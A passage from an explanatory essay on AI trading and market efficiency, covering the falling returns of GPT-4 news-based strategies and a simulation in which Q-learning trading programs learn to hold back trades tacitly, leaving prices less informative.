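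If many traders use the same model, their trades should remove the pattern it finds. The Sharpe ratio of trading on GPT-4's predictions fell from 6.54 in the last three months of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that growing use of language models made the market more efficient. I think it is weak evidence, because more than half of the fall came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The 2021 figure is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 2, because it covers only three months. In i3 Invest's interview *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working, but might do better in less efficient markets.

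*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) used news to forecast the whole American market, and reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. A model tested on old news may have been trained on text that reveals what happened next. The paper argues that GPT-3.5 was not trained to use later returns, but using newer headlines, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did, is a stronger safeguard.

### Programs that learn to hold back

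Capable traders can also leave prices less informative if they stop competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few programs are given an asset's value and trade it alongside traders who don't know it. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders. The programs earn more if they all hold back, because trading heavily would move the price close to the asset's value and shrink their profits.

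The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they still learn to hold back in two different ways.

When there was little random trading, the programs could tell from the last price whether the others had held back. They traded cautiously after a moderate price movement, but heavily after a large one, which punished any program that had tried to take more. In the same way, the two bakers kept their prices at £4 when they didn't know which day of trading would be the last.

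When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that traded heavily and lost a lot through bad luck rated heavy trading as a bad action and seldom tried it again, so the low estimate persisted. If it was lucky instead, it kept trading heavily until experience corrected its estimate.

In both cases, prices revealed less about the asset's value, and mispricing increased. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. This objection is to the word "collusion" and doesn't affect the result about prices. A more serious limitation is that the traders were simple programs in a simulated market, so the experiment doesn't show that real trading programs behave this way.

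Better learning should remove the caution that comes from a mistake, but it may not remove the caution that is profitable as long as the other traders are cautious too. Both kinds weakened when a larger number of informed programs took part. A forecaster therefore has to know how many capable traders are competing, as well as how good they are, to predict how much information they will leave out of prices.
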